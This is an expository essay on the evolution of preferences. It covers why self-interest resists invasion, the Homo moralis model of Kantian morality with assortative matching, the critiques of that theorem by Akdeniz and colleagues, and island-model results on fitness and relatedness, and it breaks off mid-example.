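# Homo Moralis and Fairness: The Evolutionary Case for Combining Social Preferences with a Universalizing Moral Motive

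## How preferences can evolve, and why self-interest is the starting point

Economists and biologists who study preference evolution ask which motives survive when people act on them and the material results decide how many descendants or imitators each person has. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, find that selection generally leads to a mixture of three motives when interactions only slightly affect anyone's chances of surviving and reproducing. People care about their own gain. They also care about their neighbours' gain, wishing them well under some conditions and ill under others. And, in the spirit of Immanuel Kant, they give some weight to what they would get if everyone acted as they do.

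Most of economics has assumed that people are purely self-interested, and evolutionary theory supports that assumption better than one might expect. Under precise conditions, no other type can displace a population of purely self-interested people. The arguments for motives beyond self-interest all start by dropping one of those conditions.

### From inherited behaviour to inherited preferences

Classical evolutionary game theory leaves out motives. Individuals inherit behaviours, and the behaviours that do well against those of others spread. Economists, by contrast, long explained choices by preferences and took the preferences as given. The indirect evolutionary approach combines the two. Preferences guide choices, choices yield material payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered the approach in 1992, and Güth named it in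 1995, as Heller and Mohlin recount in *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020).

A material payoff is what a person gains from an interaction, such as money or calories. Fitness is the expected number of individuals in the next period who inherit or copy their trait from that person, so the theory covers both genes and culture. The trait here is a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to whatever the person prefers. The function describes what someone would choose, even if they never calculate anything. It doesn't have to be connected to material payoff. A person may prefer to lose money, for example, and the theory predicts how such people fare.

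Selection might act on preferences rather than directly on behaviour because people face many kinds of interaction, some of them entirely new, and preferences can guide their choices even in the new ones, as Alger (2023) points out in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, model a similar idea by penalizing players for the complexity of their decision rules. When there is only one game to play, a fixed habit does better than reasoning from preferences, which is more complex. But when there were many games and the penalty for each game-specific rule was large enough, their simulated populations settled on types that maximize a utility function. The simulations cover a single family of games and let players know each other's preferences, so they do little more than make the approach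 plausible.

### A game of effort

A game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy can be a single number or a plan for every contingency. In a symmetric two-player game, π(x, y) is the material payoff to a player who plays x against a partner who plays y.

Take two partners who each choose how much effort to put into a joint project. Every unit of effort brings one unit of benefit to both of them, while the cost falls on the person who makes the effort and rises with its square:

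π(x, y) = x + y − x²/2

This game simplifies a public-goods example in *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013). A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest utility against the partner's strategy. A selfish player's utility is π(x, y), which rises with effort at the rate 1 − x, so the best reply is x = 1 whatever the partner chooses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's under that player's own utility function. Two selfish partners therefore choose 1 and earn 1.5 each.

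They could do better by both choosing effort 2. When both choose the same effort x, each earns 2x − x²/2, which reaches its maximum of 2 at x = 2. But a selfish person whose partner chooses 2 does best by returning to 1, which earns them 2.5 and leaves the partner with 1. The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which effort varies continuously.

### The candidate motives

An altruist, in the economist's sense, places a positive weight a on the partner's material payoff and maximizes

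π(x, y) + a·π(y, x).

A negative a makes the person spiteful. Economists use "altruism" and "spite" to describe what a person wants, whereas biologists use them to describe a behaviour's effects on fitness, whatever the individual wants. In the effort game, an extra unit of effort at level x costs the altruist x and brings each player 1. The altruist values the partner's gain at a, so the best choice is x = 1 + a. With a = 0.5 the altruist chooses 1.5, and with a = −0.5 the spiteful player chooses 0.5, giving up some income so that the partner gets less. Only an altruist who values the partner's payoff as highly as their own (a = 1) reaches the best common effort of 2.

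Altruism and spite ignore who is better off. The standard model of fairness does not. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to reduce the inequality. Write πᵢ for one's own payoff and πⱼ for the other player's. Utility is then

πᵢ − α·max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − β·max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0).

The parameter α measures behindness aversion, the dislike of earning less than the other player, and β measures aheadness aversion, the dislike of earning more. Someone ahead with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, a person would throw a dollar away to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible, so they kept β below 1. They set no upper limit on α. Someone behind with α = 4 will give up a dollar if that costs the other player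 at least $1.25.

Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that α is at least as large as β, citing experiments in which people who ranked divisions of money minded being behind much more than being ahead. They ruled out negative values of β, which would represent a taste for being ahead. They believed that some people have this taste, but left them out because such people hardly affect the equilibrium in the experiments they studied. A theory of where preferences come from, however, has to leave the signs of α and β open.

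Rearranging the formula shows how it relates to altruism and spite. A person puts weight −α on the other's payoff when behind and +β when ahead. If both parameters are positive, the same person is spiteful when behind and generous when ahead. Someone who is altruistic in both positions would have a negative α and a positive β.

In the effort game, both partners enjoy the same total benefit, so whoever works less comes out ahead. An inequity-averse player matches the partner's effort as long as that effort lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 − β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the range runs from 0.5 to 2. Two such players can settle at any common effort within this range, including the best and the worst, and neither will want to change effort alone.

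A pure universalizer judges an action by what they would get if the other player did the same, and so maximizes π(x, x). In the effort game, they choose 2 regardless of the partner. A complete altruist also chooses 2, so the effort game cannot distinguish them, but a stag hunt can. Two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 1 for certain, while the stag is worth more than 1 to each hunter, but only if both go after it. An altruist who expects the partner to hunt hare also hunts hare, because going after the stag alone helps nobody. A pure universalizer goes for the stag, since both would be better off if both did so. Alger and Weibull stress that altruism, inequity aversion and a concern for efficiency all depend on the payoffs the players actually receive, whereas a pure universalizer's choice does not depend on what the other player does.

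### Why self-interest resists invasion

To find out which of these motives would last, theorists imagine a population of one type, the resident, and introduce a few people of another type, the mutant. The resident is evolutionarily stable against the mutant if residents earn more on average than mutants whenever mutants are rare enough. Suppose the population is very large, people meet at random, and each person's preferences are private information, so people may know how common each type is but not which type they are facing.

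Let the residents be selfish and play x*, and let the mutants, whatever drives them, play z. If mutants make up a share ε of the population, everyone meets a mutant with probability ε. Residents do better than mutants when

(1 − ε)·π(x*, x*) + ε·π(x*, z) > (1 − ε)·π(z, x*) + ε·π(z, z).

As ε shrinks towards zero, only the comparison between π(x*, x*) and π(z, x*) remains. Selfish residents chose x* because it yields the highest material payoff against x*. Any mutant who does something materially inferior against x* therefore earns less, whether it acts from love, envy or principle. It matters here that preferences are hidden, because residents then cannot treat a mutant differently from how they treat each other.

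In the effort game, the residents' advantage is (z − 1)²/2, however many mutants there are. An altruist with a = 0.5 falls behind by 0.125 per encounter, and so does a spiteful player with a = −0.5. The altruist's extra effort benefits partners but lowers the altruist's own payoff, and under random matching those partners are as likely to be selfish as anyone else's. Even a prosperous population of altruists is vulnerable, because where everyone chooses 2 and earns 2, the first selfish mutant earns 2.5.

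Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, showed this in a very general setting. They assumed only that types with higher payoffs grow faster and that society divides into many interacting subgroups. When nobody can observe preferences, individualistic ones are locally stable in essentially any standard environment, meaning that they withstand small disturbances. In a large set of environments they are globally stable, meaning that they win out from any starting mixture. They offered this as an evolutionary reason why individualistic preferences are so prevalent. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reached a closely related conclusion for games with finitely many actions. When preferences are hidden and matching is random, a stable population plays a Nash equilibrium of the material game, just as selfish people would.

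Selection acts on what people do, so it cannot remove a motive that produces the same behaviour as self-interest. Alger calls types with such motives behavioural alikes and states the theorem only for mutants outside that class. In the effort game, inequity-averse mutants match their partners' effort. Nearly all their partners are selfish residents who choose 1, so the mutants also choose 1 and earn the same as the residents. A sense of fairness could therefore exist in such a population without affecting behaviour or payoffs. The theorem gives stronger support to the claim that people will behave selfishly in a given game than to the claim that their motives will be selfish.

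The older theory of inherited behaviour gives no single answer in the stag hunt, because "always stag" and "always hare" are both evolutionarily stable. Alger counts it as an advantage of the indirect approach that one utility function, the maximization of one's own fitness, is stable regardless. This settles what people want, but not which of the two conventions they will follow.

### Three assumptions that can fail

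Alger and Weibull (2019) concluded in their survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, that selection favours self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. Alger and colleagues describe similar conditions as sufficient for self-interest to resist invasion and, except in knife-edge cases, necessary. They add that the population must be homogeneous, with no division by sex or age, and that people's beliefs about one another must be statistically correct.

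If partners can see each other's preferences, a preference works as a commitment that can change what the partner does, and self-interest becomes unstable in virtually all games.

In a small population, spite gives an advantage. Suppose there are ten selfish people and one slightly spiteful person, with a = −0.1 and an effort of 0.9. The spiteful person loses 0.005 per encounter through their own choice. But each of the others meets this person in a tenth of their encounters and loses 0.1 each time, an average of 0.01 per encounter. The spiteful person never meets someone like themselves, so they avoid that loss and end up 0.005 ahead. Alger notes that in many other games, the arrival of a mutant in a small population also changes the strategy the selfish residents play. Both effects fade as the population grows, and Ok and Vega-Redondo's result holds for finite populations that are large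 enough.

Random matching is the hardest of the three assumptions to defend for human beings. People deal with the neighbours they learn from, and they grow up with siblings who inherit from the same parents. They also choose their company, and *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that selfish preferences can fail to prevail when preferences affect who pairs with whom. Assortativity, written σ, measures how much more likely a rare type is to meet its own type than it would be under random matching. Suppose σ is 0.1, so that mutants meet fellow mutants in a tenth of their encounters however rare they are, and suppose the mutants are mild altruists with a = 0.1. Each loses 0.005 through their own extra effort and gains on average 0.01 from the extra effort of other mutants. They spread at the expense of the selfish residents, as would altruists with any weight between 0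 and 2σ. Across games in general, however, altruism holds up less well than a combination of self-interest and universalization, which Alger and Weibull showed to be the stable type when preferences are hidden and matching is assortative.

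## The case for self-interest plus morality alone

In their 2013 model, Alger and Weibull looked for a type that could hold out against all others. They allowed almost any continuous utility function as a competitor, including altruism, spite, inequity aversion and a fixed attachment to one strategy. The type they arrived at maximizes

(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x).

The Homo moralis utility function is a weighted average of the player's actual material payoff and the payoff the player would get if the partner used the same strategy. The weight on the second payoff, κ, is the degree of morality, which runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for a pure universalizer. In the model, the stable κ equals the assortativity σ.

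### How rare types come to meet each other

In the model, people from a very large population meet in pairs and cannot see each other's preferences. Mutants make up a share ε of the population. The number σ is the probability that a resident meets a resident minus the probability that a mutant meets a resident, in the limit as ε approaches zero. Under random matching the two probabilities are equal, so σ is 0. When mutants are very rare, residents almost always meet other residents, so σ is the chance that a mutant's partner is also a mutant.

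That chance can stay well above zero no matter how rare the mutants are. Suppose each child copies the preferences of one parent, chosen at random. A child with a rare mutant preference almost certainly has one mutant parent and one resident parent, and a sibling copies the mutant parent half the time. σ is therefore 0.5 between full siblings, which is also their genetic relatedness, and 0.25 between half-siblings. The same calculation applies to genes and to values learned at home.

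Assortativity can arise even if nobody recognizes anyone else's type. Alger and Weibull give the example of business students who form partnerships after graduating. A teacher changes the ethics course, and 40 students in a class of 100 adopt the new values. If half of all partnerships are between classmates, a convert partners with another convert with probability 0.5 × 39/99, or about 0.2. Assortativity arises here because new values spread through the same groups in which people later look for partners. For σ to be exactly zero, how traits spread would have to be unrelated to who interacts with whom, which Alger and Weibull consider unrealistic for most human interactions. This is a good reason to expect some assortativity, but it gives no estimate of how much there is in any actual society.

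Since σ can differ from one interaction to another, so can morality. The same person should be highly moral towards family and nearly selfish in a large anonymous market. If people can also see which group a partner belongs to, and a new preference starts out in a single group, then a mutant who deals with an outsider always faces a resident. The predicted degree of morality is then zero between groups and positive within them. Alger and Weibull list language, ethnicity, nationality and religion as possible applications, and concede that these may be controversial. The payoffs of the game do not affect κ. Paying people to do the right thing therefore changes their behavior by changing π, but does not weaken their moral motive as long as the matching process stays the same.

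### The theorem and its conditions

People in the model know how common each type is and how likely they are to meet it. Each type plays a strategy that maximizes its own expected utility over the partners it may meet. When both types do this, their strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A resident type is evolutionarily stable against a mutant type if residents earn a higher material payoff than mutants in every such equilibrium, at every mutant share below some threshold. A type is evolutionarily unstable if some mutant type earns a higher material payoff than it does in every equilibrium whenever the mutant is rare enough.

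The game must be symmetric, and payoffs and utilities must be continuous. The set of strategies must be compact and convex, such as the set of effort levels between zero and some maximum. A resident strategy of a type is a best reply to itself under that type's utility function, so a population made up only of that type could play it.

The theorem has two parts. First, if Homo moralis with κ = σ has only one best reply to each of its resident strategies, it is evolutionarily stable against all types except its behavioural alikes. These are types that can, when vanishingly rare, play the same strategy as the residents in equilibrium. Second, suppose that for every strategy there is a possible mutant that always plays it, whatever the partner does. Then any type with exactly one resident strategy is unstable if that strategy is not also a resident strategy of Homo moralis with κ = σ.

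Both parts distinguish types only by their behavior. Some mutant can invade a selfish population when σ is positive and selfish people behave differently from Homo moralis with κ = σ, but the two sometimes behave alike. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator 2. Homo moralis defects in this game up to κ = 0.25, cooperates from κ = 2/3 upwards, and randomizes in between. Selfishness is therefore not unstable in this game when σ is below 0.25. It also survives at any σ in situations where a person's payoff doesn't depend on others, because the right thing to do there is to look after oneself.

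### Why a rare mutant cannot gain

The proof turns on a coincidence between two formulas. Let the residents play x* and let a rare mutant play z. The mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and a fellow mutant with probability σ, so its average material payoff is

(1 − σ)·π(z, x*) + σ·π(z, z).

This is the utility that Homo moralis with κ = σ assigns to playing z against x*. Residents of that type chose x* because no other strategy makes the expression larger. At z = x* it equals π(x*, x*), which is what residents earn from each other. A mutant who plays anything else earns less, because the theorem's uniqueness condition ensures that x* is the only maximizer. Since payoffs are continuous, the result for a mutant share of zero also holds for small positive shares.

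The second part uses the same argument in reverse. If the residents play a strategy that does not maximize the expression, some other strategy gives it a higher value, and a mutant who always plays that other strategy earns more than the residents do.

In the effort game of the previous section, where π(x, y) = x + y − x²/2, the utility of Homo moralis is (1 + κ)x + (1 − κ)y − x²/2, which is highest at x = 1 + κ, whatever the partner does. When σ = 0.5, residents with κ = 0.5 choose effort 1.5 and earn 1.875 each. A mutant who chooses z earns (z − 1.5)²/2 less. Selfish mutants, who choose 1, lose 0.125 because the effort they save doesn't make up for half their partners also choosing 1. Pure universalizers, who choose 2, also lose 0.125 because half their partners choose only 1.5. The stable population earns more than a selfish one, but less than it would at the best common effort.

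The theorem also covers situations where the two people have different roles, as long as each is equally likely to get either role and a strategy specifies what to do in both. Suppose one person has 10 units of wealth and the other has 2, chance decides who is rich, and the rich one may give some away. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, Homo moralis gives nothing when κ is 0.2 or less, 2 units when κ = 0.5, and 4 when κ = 1, which leaves both with 6. This looks like fairness, though the utility function doesn't include the gap between the two people. Giving can raise utility in the model because an extra unit of wealth adds more to a poor person's well-being, and a person who universalizes also imagines being the one who receives. Alger and Weibull add that such a person may still feel a concern for fairness.

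### Where morality and altruism differ

An altruist who puts weight a on the partner's payoff chooses effort 1 + a in the effort game, so altruists with a = κ behave identically to Homo moralis. The match also arises in other games. Let π₁ be the effect on a player's payoff of a small increase in the player's own strategy, and π₂ the effect of a small increase in the partner's. At a symmetric equilibrium inside the range of possible strategies, an altruist needs π₁ + a·π₂ = 0, because a small change in the altruist's strategy also changes the partner's payoff, which the altruist weights by a. Homo moralis needs π₁ + κ·π₂ = 0, because it gives weight κ to what would happen if the partner made the same change. When a = κ = σ, the altruist is a behavioural alike of Homo moralis in the effort game, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

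An altruist and homo moralis can choose differently when a change helps only if people make it together, as in the stag hunt. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) discuss a coordination game of this kind in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*. Suppose two people each follow convention A or convention B. Each gets 1 if both follow A, 3 if both follow B, and nothing if they fail to match. Where everyone follows A, an altruist does the same, however large *a* is. Homo moralis compares 1 from staying with 3κ from switching, so it switches if κ is above 1/3.

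This difference matters for evolution when σ = 0.5. Suppose the residents are altruists stuck in convention A, and a few mutants with κ = 0.5 follow B. The mutants earn nothing from residents and 3 from each other, or 1.5 on average, while residents earn about 1, so the mutants spread. If the altruists had followed B instead, they would have behaved just like Homo moralis and earned as much. Whether altruism is stable in this game therefore depends on which convention the altruists follow, whereas Homo moralis never settles in the bad one.

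Universalizing can leave other people worse off than selfishness would. Alger and Weibull describe a game, suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people who choose the same action get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who picks the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone picks the first action and so earns nothing. A selfish visitor picks the second action, which earns the visitor 1 and the host 2, and a full altruist does the same. A pure universalizer chooses by tossing a fair coin, because that strategy would be best if both people used it. The host then gets 1 on average instead of 2.

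### Groups of any size

In 2016 Alger and Weibull extended the theorem from pairs to groups of any size. In a pair, a mutant's partner either is another mutant or isn't, so one number describes the matching. In a larger group, a rare mutant may find no other mutants, one, or several, so the model must include the probability of each case. This list of probabilities is the assortativity profile. The stable type is Homo moralis with a morality profile equal to the assortativity profile. It evaluates a strategy by imagining that none, one or several of the others adopt it too, and weights each case by the corresponding probability.

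The simplest version keeps a single κ. In *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, Fosgerau and Weibull (2026) have a moral person evaluate a strategy as if each other player would switch to it with probability κ, independently of the rest. They stress that this is a thought experiment for ranking strategies, and that the moral person doesn't believe anyone will actually switch. If n people play the effort game and everyone benefits from everyone's effort, a person of this type chooses 1 + (n − 1)κ. In a group of five with κ = 0.25, that person chooses 2, while a selfish member chooses 1 and the best common effort is 5. Fosgerau and Weibull apply the model to a consumer in a large population who decides whether to buy a polluting good. A selfish consumer almost ignores the damage, since nearly all of it falls on others. A consumer with degree of morality κ buys only if the good's value to them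 exceeds its price by more than a share κ of the environmental cost, leaving aside any tax refund.

A single number, such as the expected number of imitators, does not always determine how strong a moral motive is. Suppose a project succeeds only if all three members of a group contribute, and each of the other two copies a given member's strategy with probability 0.5. Both copy a quarter of the time if they do so independently, but half the time if they either both copy or both don't. The expected number of imitators is one in either case, but the moral reason to contribute is twice as strong in the second.

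### The objection from coin tosses and roles

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, presented a counterexample to the first part of the 2013 theorem. In their game two partners again choose efforts x and y, with payoffs

π(x, y) = A·(x⁴ + y⁴)^(1/4) − x².

The constant A, about 3.36, makes each partner's benefit 4x when both choose x. The exponent 4 makes the joint benefit depend more on the harder-working partner. When σ = 0.5, Homo moralis with κ = 0.5 has a single resident strategy, 1.5, which earns residents 3.75. Homo moralis also has only one best reply to that strategy, so the theorem's condition holds.

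The mutant in the counterexample likes efforts of 1.45 and 1.55 equally well and better than any other, and it tosses a fair coin to choose between them. It earns about 3.7512. Varying its effort raises its average cost by 0.0025, but two partners produce slightly more when their efforts are unequal than when they split the same total equally. The average benefit is 6 between two residents, 6.0025 when the mutant meets a resident, and 6.0050 when it meets another mutant tossing a separate coin. Averaged over the two kinds of partner, the mutant's benefit rises by a little under 0.0038, which is more than the added cost. A mutant that always chose 1.45, or always 1.55, would earn about 3.749 and fail.

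Akdeniz and colleagues called this a relatively minor failure. The original proof relied on a lemma that assumes concave utility functions, and the utility function of a mutant with two separate favourite efforts isn't concave. Their repair removes the counterexample by admitting only mutants whose utility is concave at the equilibria in question. The theorem probably didn't need the repair. The 2013 definition of equilibrium assigns each type one element of the strategy set, so if that set consists of effort levels, players can't randomize between them. In their 2023 follow-up, Akdeniz and colleagues no longer dispute the theorem as stated.

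In their 2020 paper, Akdeniz and colleagues also questioned the exemption for behavioural alikes. When the benefit depends only on the lower of the two partners' efforts, with π(x, y) = 4·min(x, y) − x², and σ is 0.5, homo moralis with κ = 0.5 can settle at any common effort from 1 to 2. They construct a mutant that plays 1 when the residents play 1 and it is vanishingly rare, which makes it an alike. But at any positive mutant share ε, there is an equilibrium in which residents play 1 + ε/2, mutants play 1 + ε, and the mutants earn ε²/4 more. This advantage is tiny and depends on residents adjusting their effort as the mutant share changes, but it shows that a type the theorem treats as harmless may be able to invade.

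The more serious part of the objection concerns what happens once people can randomize or take on different roles, as people surely do. Let the benefit depend only on the harder-working partner:

π(x, y) = 4·max(x, y) − x².

One partner's effort is now wasted, so it is best for one to work and the other to rest. Suppose a coin toss that both can see assigns the roles. With σ = 0.5, a Homo moralis chooses an effort of 2 when working and 1 when resting. They choose 1 when resting because they imagine what would happen if the partner also chose 1, but this effort costs 1 and benefits nobody. Averaged over the roles, residents of this type earn 5.5. Altruists with a = 0.5 choose 3 when working and 0 when resting. As rare mutants, they average 5.5 against residents and 7.5 with each other, so they earn 6.5 overall and invade. When altruists are the residents, they earn 7.5, while a mutant Homo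 moralis earns 6.5 and cannot invade.

The result is similar without roles if people choose at random between equally good efforts. A population of Homo moralis then spreads its efforts evenly between 1 and 2 and earns about 4.33. A mutant that chooses 0 or 3 with equal probability earns 4.5 against it. Altruists spread their efforts from 0 to 3 and earn 5.

In these cases, Homo moralis universalizes the wrong thing. They imagine their partner copying the effort they choose, but two mutants share a strategy and may choose different efforts if they randomize or have different roles. Akdeniz and colleagues therefore define a generalized Homo moralis, who universalizes the whole strategy, meaning the probabilities in a mixed strategy or the pair of actions for the two roles. Such a resident maximizes what a rare mutant could earn, so no mutant can earn more than the resident when it first appears.

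Universalizing the whole plan, however, brings morality very close to altruism. Consider a rare mutant who follows the same mixed strategy as everybody else, except that it plays some action x slightly more often. It receives the payoff from playing x against its partners. With probability σ its partner is another mutant, who also plays x slightly more often, so the mutant also faces x more often. The total effect on its average payoff is the payoff to the player who uses x plus σ times the payoff to the player who faces it. An altruist with a = σ ranks actions by this same sum. So whenever a population of generalized Homo moralis is in equilibrium, altruists with a = σ could be in the same equilibrium. Akdeniz and colleagues proved this for mixed strategies in 2020 and for roles in 2023, and concluded that a stable preference, if there is one, leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism.

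The hawk-dove game illustrates the result. Two animals or people contest a prize worth v. Each can fight or yield, and the loser of a fight suffers harm c, which is greater than v. Alger and Weibull treat the probability of fighting as the strategy and find that, in equilibrium, Homo moralis and altruists with a = κ both fight with probability (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) times v/c.

### What is left of the theorem

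Alger and Weibull do not seem to have replied directly to these papers, but in *Evolution and Kantian morality* (2022) they corrected their own theorem for larger groups. According to the 2016 theorem, a type is unstable if it shares no resident strategy with the right Homo moralis. The 2022 paper shows that this fails when there are no resident strategies to share. Its example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie pays 1, a loss pays 0 and a win pays somewhere between 1 and 2, say 1.5. Homo moralis with κ between 0 and 1 favours everybody choosing the same move, since ties pay more than the average of a win, a loss and a tie. But if everybody chooses rock, switching to paper earns 1.5 against the actual partner and would still earn 1 if everybody switched. The same holds for paper and scissors, and mixing is worse for this player than a pure choice. The game therefore has no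 equilibrium, and under the theorem as first stated, the same type was both stable and unstable.

In 2023 Akdeniz and colleagues made a similar complaint about the 2013 definition of stability. The definition requires residents to earn more in every equilibrium, so when no equilibrium exists, the condition holds automatically, without any comparison of payoffs. Alger and Weibull had noted this case in a footnote to their 2013 proof and counted the type as stable. That is logically valid, but it gives no evolutionary reason to expect such a type.

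In the correction, Alger and Weibull restore the instability result by assuming that the utility of Homo moralis is concave in the player's own strategy, which ensures that equilibria exist. Under that assumption, any type with a concave utility function is unstable if it shares no resident strategy with Homo moralis. This strengthens the 2013 theorem in one respect, because the unstable type may have several resident strategies. The successful invader is also Homo moralis itself, whereas the earlier proof needed a mutant that always plays one particular strategy.

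The prediction about behaviour holds up well here. In games like the effort game, where suitable equilibria exist and nobody gains by randomizing, both sides expect people to behave as if they put weight σ on something beyond their own payoff, and both expect selfish behaviour to lose out. When randomizing or taking turns is beneficial, the theorem still applies if a strategy is defined as the whole plan, which the 2013 framework allows. Alger and Weibull used such strategies for hawk-dove and for games with assigned roles. Altruists defeat a version of Homo moralis that universalizes single actions rather than whole plans.

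The claim that selection favours morality over altruism is much weaker than it appeared in the 2013 paper. Where each type has only one equilibrium, the theory can't distinguish morality from altruism. It favours universalization only where altruists might get stuck in an equilibrium that they could improve on by changing together, as in the coordination game with two conventions. Such situations may well be common in social life, but they are a narrower basis for a Kantian motive than the theorem first suggests. Akdeniz and colleagues also question whether preferences are hidden and whether the theory fits what biologists know of other species.

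The model also leaves out competition between neighbours. Alger and Weibull define π as an increment to fitness, so a person who earns more leaves correspondingly more descendants or imitators. The partner's effort changes one's own π, but the partner's payoff does not affect one's fitness. Selection therefore does not produce a separate concern for the partner's gains, kindly or spiteful, alongside self-interest and morality. That changes if neighbours compete for the same land, jobs or mates, because one person's material gain can then lower another's fitness. Akdeniz and colleagues noted in 2020 that departures from selfishness do not evolve at all if people compete with their own kind as much as they play the game with them.

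## Why small stakes add a concern for others' payoffs

Alger and colleagues add competition between neighbours to the theory by separating material payoff from fitness. In their model, people earn payoffs in a game, and those payoffs affect how well each person's children or imitators compete for a limited number of places. A neighbour who earns more may then crowd out one's own descendants. When the game has only a tiny effect on fitness, the preferences that resist invasion combine self-interest, universalization and a concern for how one's payoff compares with the neighbours'.

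### The island model

The setting is the island model, which the biologist Sewall Wright devised in 1931. The population consists of infinitely many islands, or villages, each with n adults. Alger and colleagues chose this model because human ancestors probably lived for more than a million years in groups of 5 to 150 adults, with limited migration between them.

Each period has two phases. In the first, the adults on each island play a symmetric game together. Their preferences are private, and each chooses a strategy based on what the neighbours are likely to do. The strategies determine everyone's material payoff. In the second phase, the payoffs determine who survives and how many children each adult has. Each child moves to a random other island with positive probability m. The native and immigrant children on each island then compete for the places of the adults who died, and those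 who don't get a place die. Each island therefore starts the next period with n adults. The same model can describe culture if the "children" are people who copy an adult's preferences and m is the probability that they look outside their own village for someone to copy.

Limited migration has two effects. First, some children stay at home, so a new preference that appears in one person may soon have several carriers on the same island. These mutants then meet each other even when they are extremely rare in the whole population. Relatedness, r, is the average share of a mutant's neighbours who descend from the same first mutant. It replaces the assortativity σ of the 2013 model, but it follows from group size, migration and survival. If all children leave, or if groups are infinitely large, r is zero.

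The other effect is that neighbours' children compete for the same places. A person's fitness therefore depends on their own payoff, their neighbours' payoffs and the average payoff in the population. Alger and colleagues assume that fitness rises with one's own payoff and falls with the population average. A neighbour's gain may lower or raise a person's fitness, but never raises it by more than an equal gain in that person's own payoff would. Because the number of places is fixed, average fitness is always 1, and an equal rise in everyone's payoff changes nobody's fitness.

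### When a mutant succeeds

The first carrier of a new preference has only residents as neighbours, but later carriers may live beside siblings and cousins who share it. The first carrier's success is therefore a poor guide to how well the preference will do. In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) criticized earlier work for considering only this first generation. They instead used a measure called lineage fitness, which they first applied to inherited strategies rather than preferences.

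A mutant's local lineage consists of all their descendants who live as adults on the same island. Since adults can always die and children can always leave, every local lineage dies out sooner or later. The mutation lasts only if its emigrants found enough new lineages elsewhere. Lineage fitness is the average fitness of the members of a local lineage over the whole time it exists. With two adults per island, it is

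W = (1 − r)·(fitness beside a resident) + r·(fitness beside another mutant).

Suppose r is 0.25, and a mutant leaves 0.9 successors on average beside a resident and 1.4 beside another mutant. Then W is 0.675 + 0.35 = 1.025, and the mutant type can spread even though its members do badly among residents. In larger groups, the average covers every possible number of mutant neighbours, from none to n − 1, weighting each by its probability.

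Residents have a lineage fitness of 1 because the population stays the same size. A mutant type is certain to die out if its lineage fitness is at most 1, so a resident type is uninvadable if no mutant type's lineage fitness exceeds 1 in any equilibrium. Unlike the 2013 theorem, this criterion needs no exemption for behavioural alikes, because a mutant type that behaves exactly like the residents has a lineage fitness of 1 and eventually dies out by chance. The alikes would be equally uninvadable if they were the residents.

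Proposition 1 turns the question about preferences into one about behaviour. A utility function is uninvadable if and only if every strategy that a population with that function could play in equilibrium is uninvadable as an inherited strategy. Mutants are so rare that residents ignore them and keep playing some strategy x. Whatever their utility function, the mutants end up playing some strategy y against x, so if no inherited strategy can invade x, no mutant utility function can either. Conversely, if residents might play a strategy that some strategy y can invade, mutants who prefer to play y whatever anyone else does can invade too.

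Because of the word "every" in Proposition 1, a population's utility function counts as invadable even if the population could settle on either of two conventions and mutants could invade only one of them. But an uninvadable function doesn't have to produce every uninvadable strategy.

### Large stakes and preferences over fitness

Without any assumption about the size of the stakes, Alger and colleagues find that uninvadable behaviour looks like Homo moralis, but with fitness in place of material payoff. Let w(x, y) be the fitness of someone who plays x beside a neighbour who plays y, given what the rest of the population does. For pairs, the utility function in Proposition 2 is

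(1 − r)·w(x, y) + r·w(x, x).

This function is uninvadable if it leads to only one resident strategy and r and w are calculated for a population that plays that strategy. Every uninvadable strategy is also an equilibrium under the function calculated for it. *Evolutionary Foundations of Morality and Altruism* (Alger, 2022) gives the rule against killing one's neighbour as an example of a norm that such preferences easily explain.

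But r can depend on the strategy. If a strategy helps people live longer, for example, they spend more time beside their descendants, which raises relatedness. A person with this utility function would have to change the weight on universalization for each strategy they considered. Alger and colleagues question whether such a function is useful for analysis.

The difficulty disappears for small changes in behaviour, which are the subject of Proposition 3. If strategies are numbers and all the functions are smooth, two effects on a person's fitness must sum to zero at an uninvadable strategy: the effect of a small change in their own strategy, and r times the effect of the same change by all their neighbours. This is a version of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Here r has the value it takes when everyone plays the resident strategy. A small change in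 the chance of living beside relatives has no effect, because everyone then has a fitness of 1 whoever their neighbours are. The rule is only a necessary condition, so a strategy can satisfy it and still be open to invasion.

Lehmann and colleagues show that this gap matters. They compare two simple goals, both with a fixed r. An altruist maximizes their own fitness plus r times the neighbours' fitness, while a universalizer maximizes the function in Proposition 2. In their example, two adults share an island, one of them dies each period, and the number of children an adult has is proportional to

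1 + x − b·xy − c·x².

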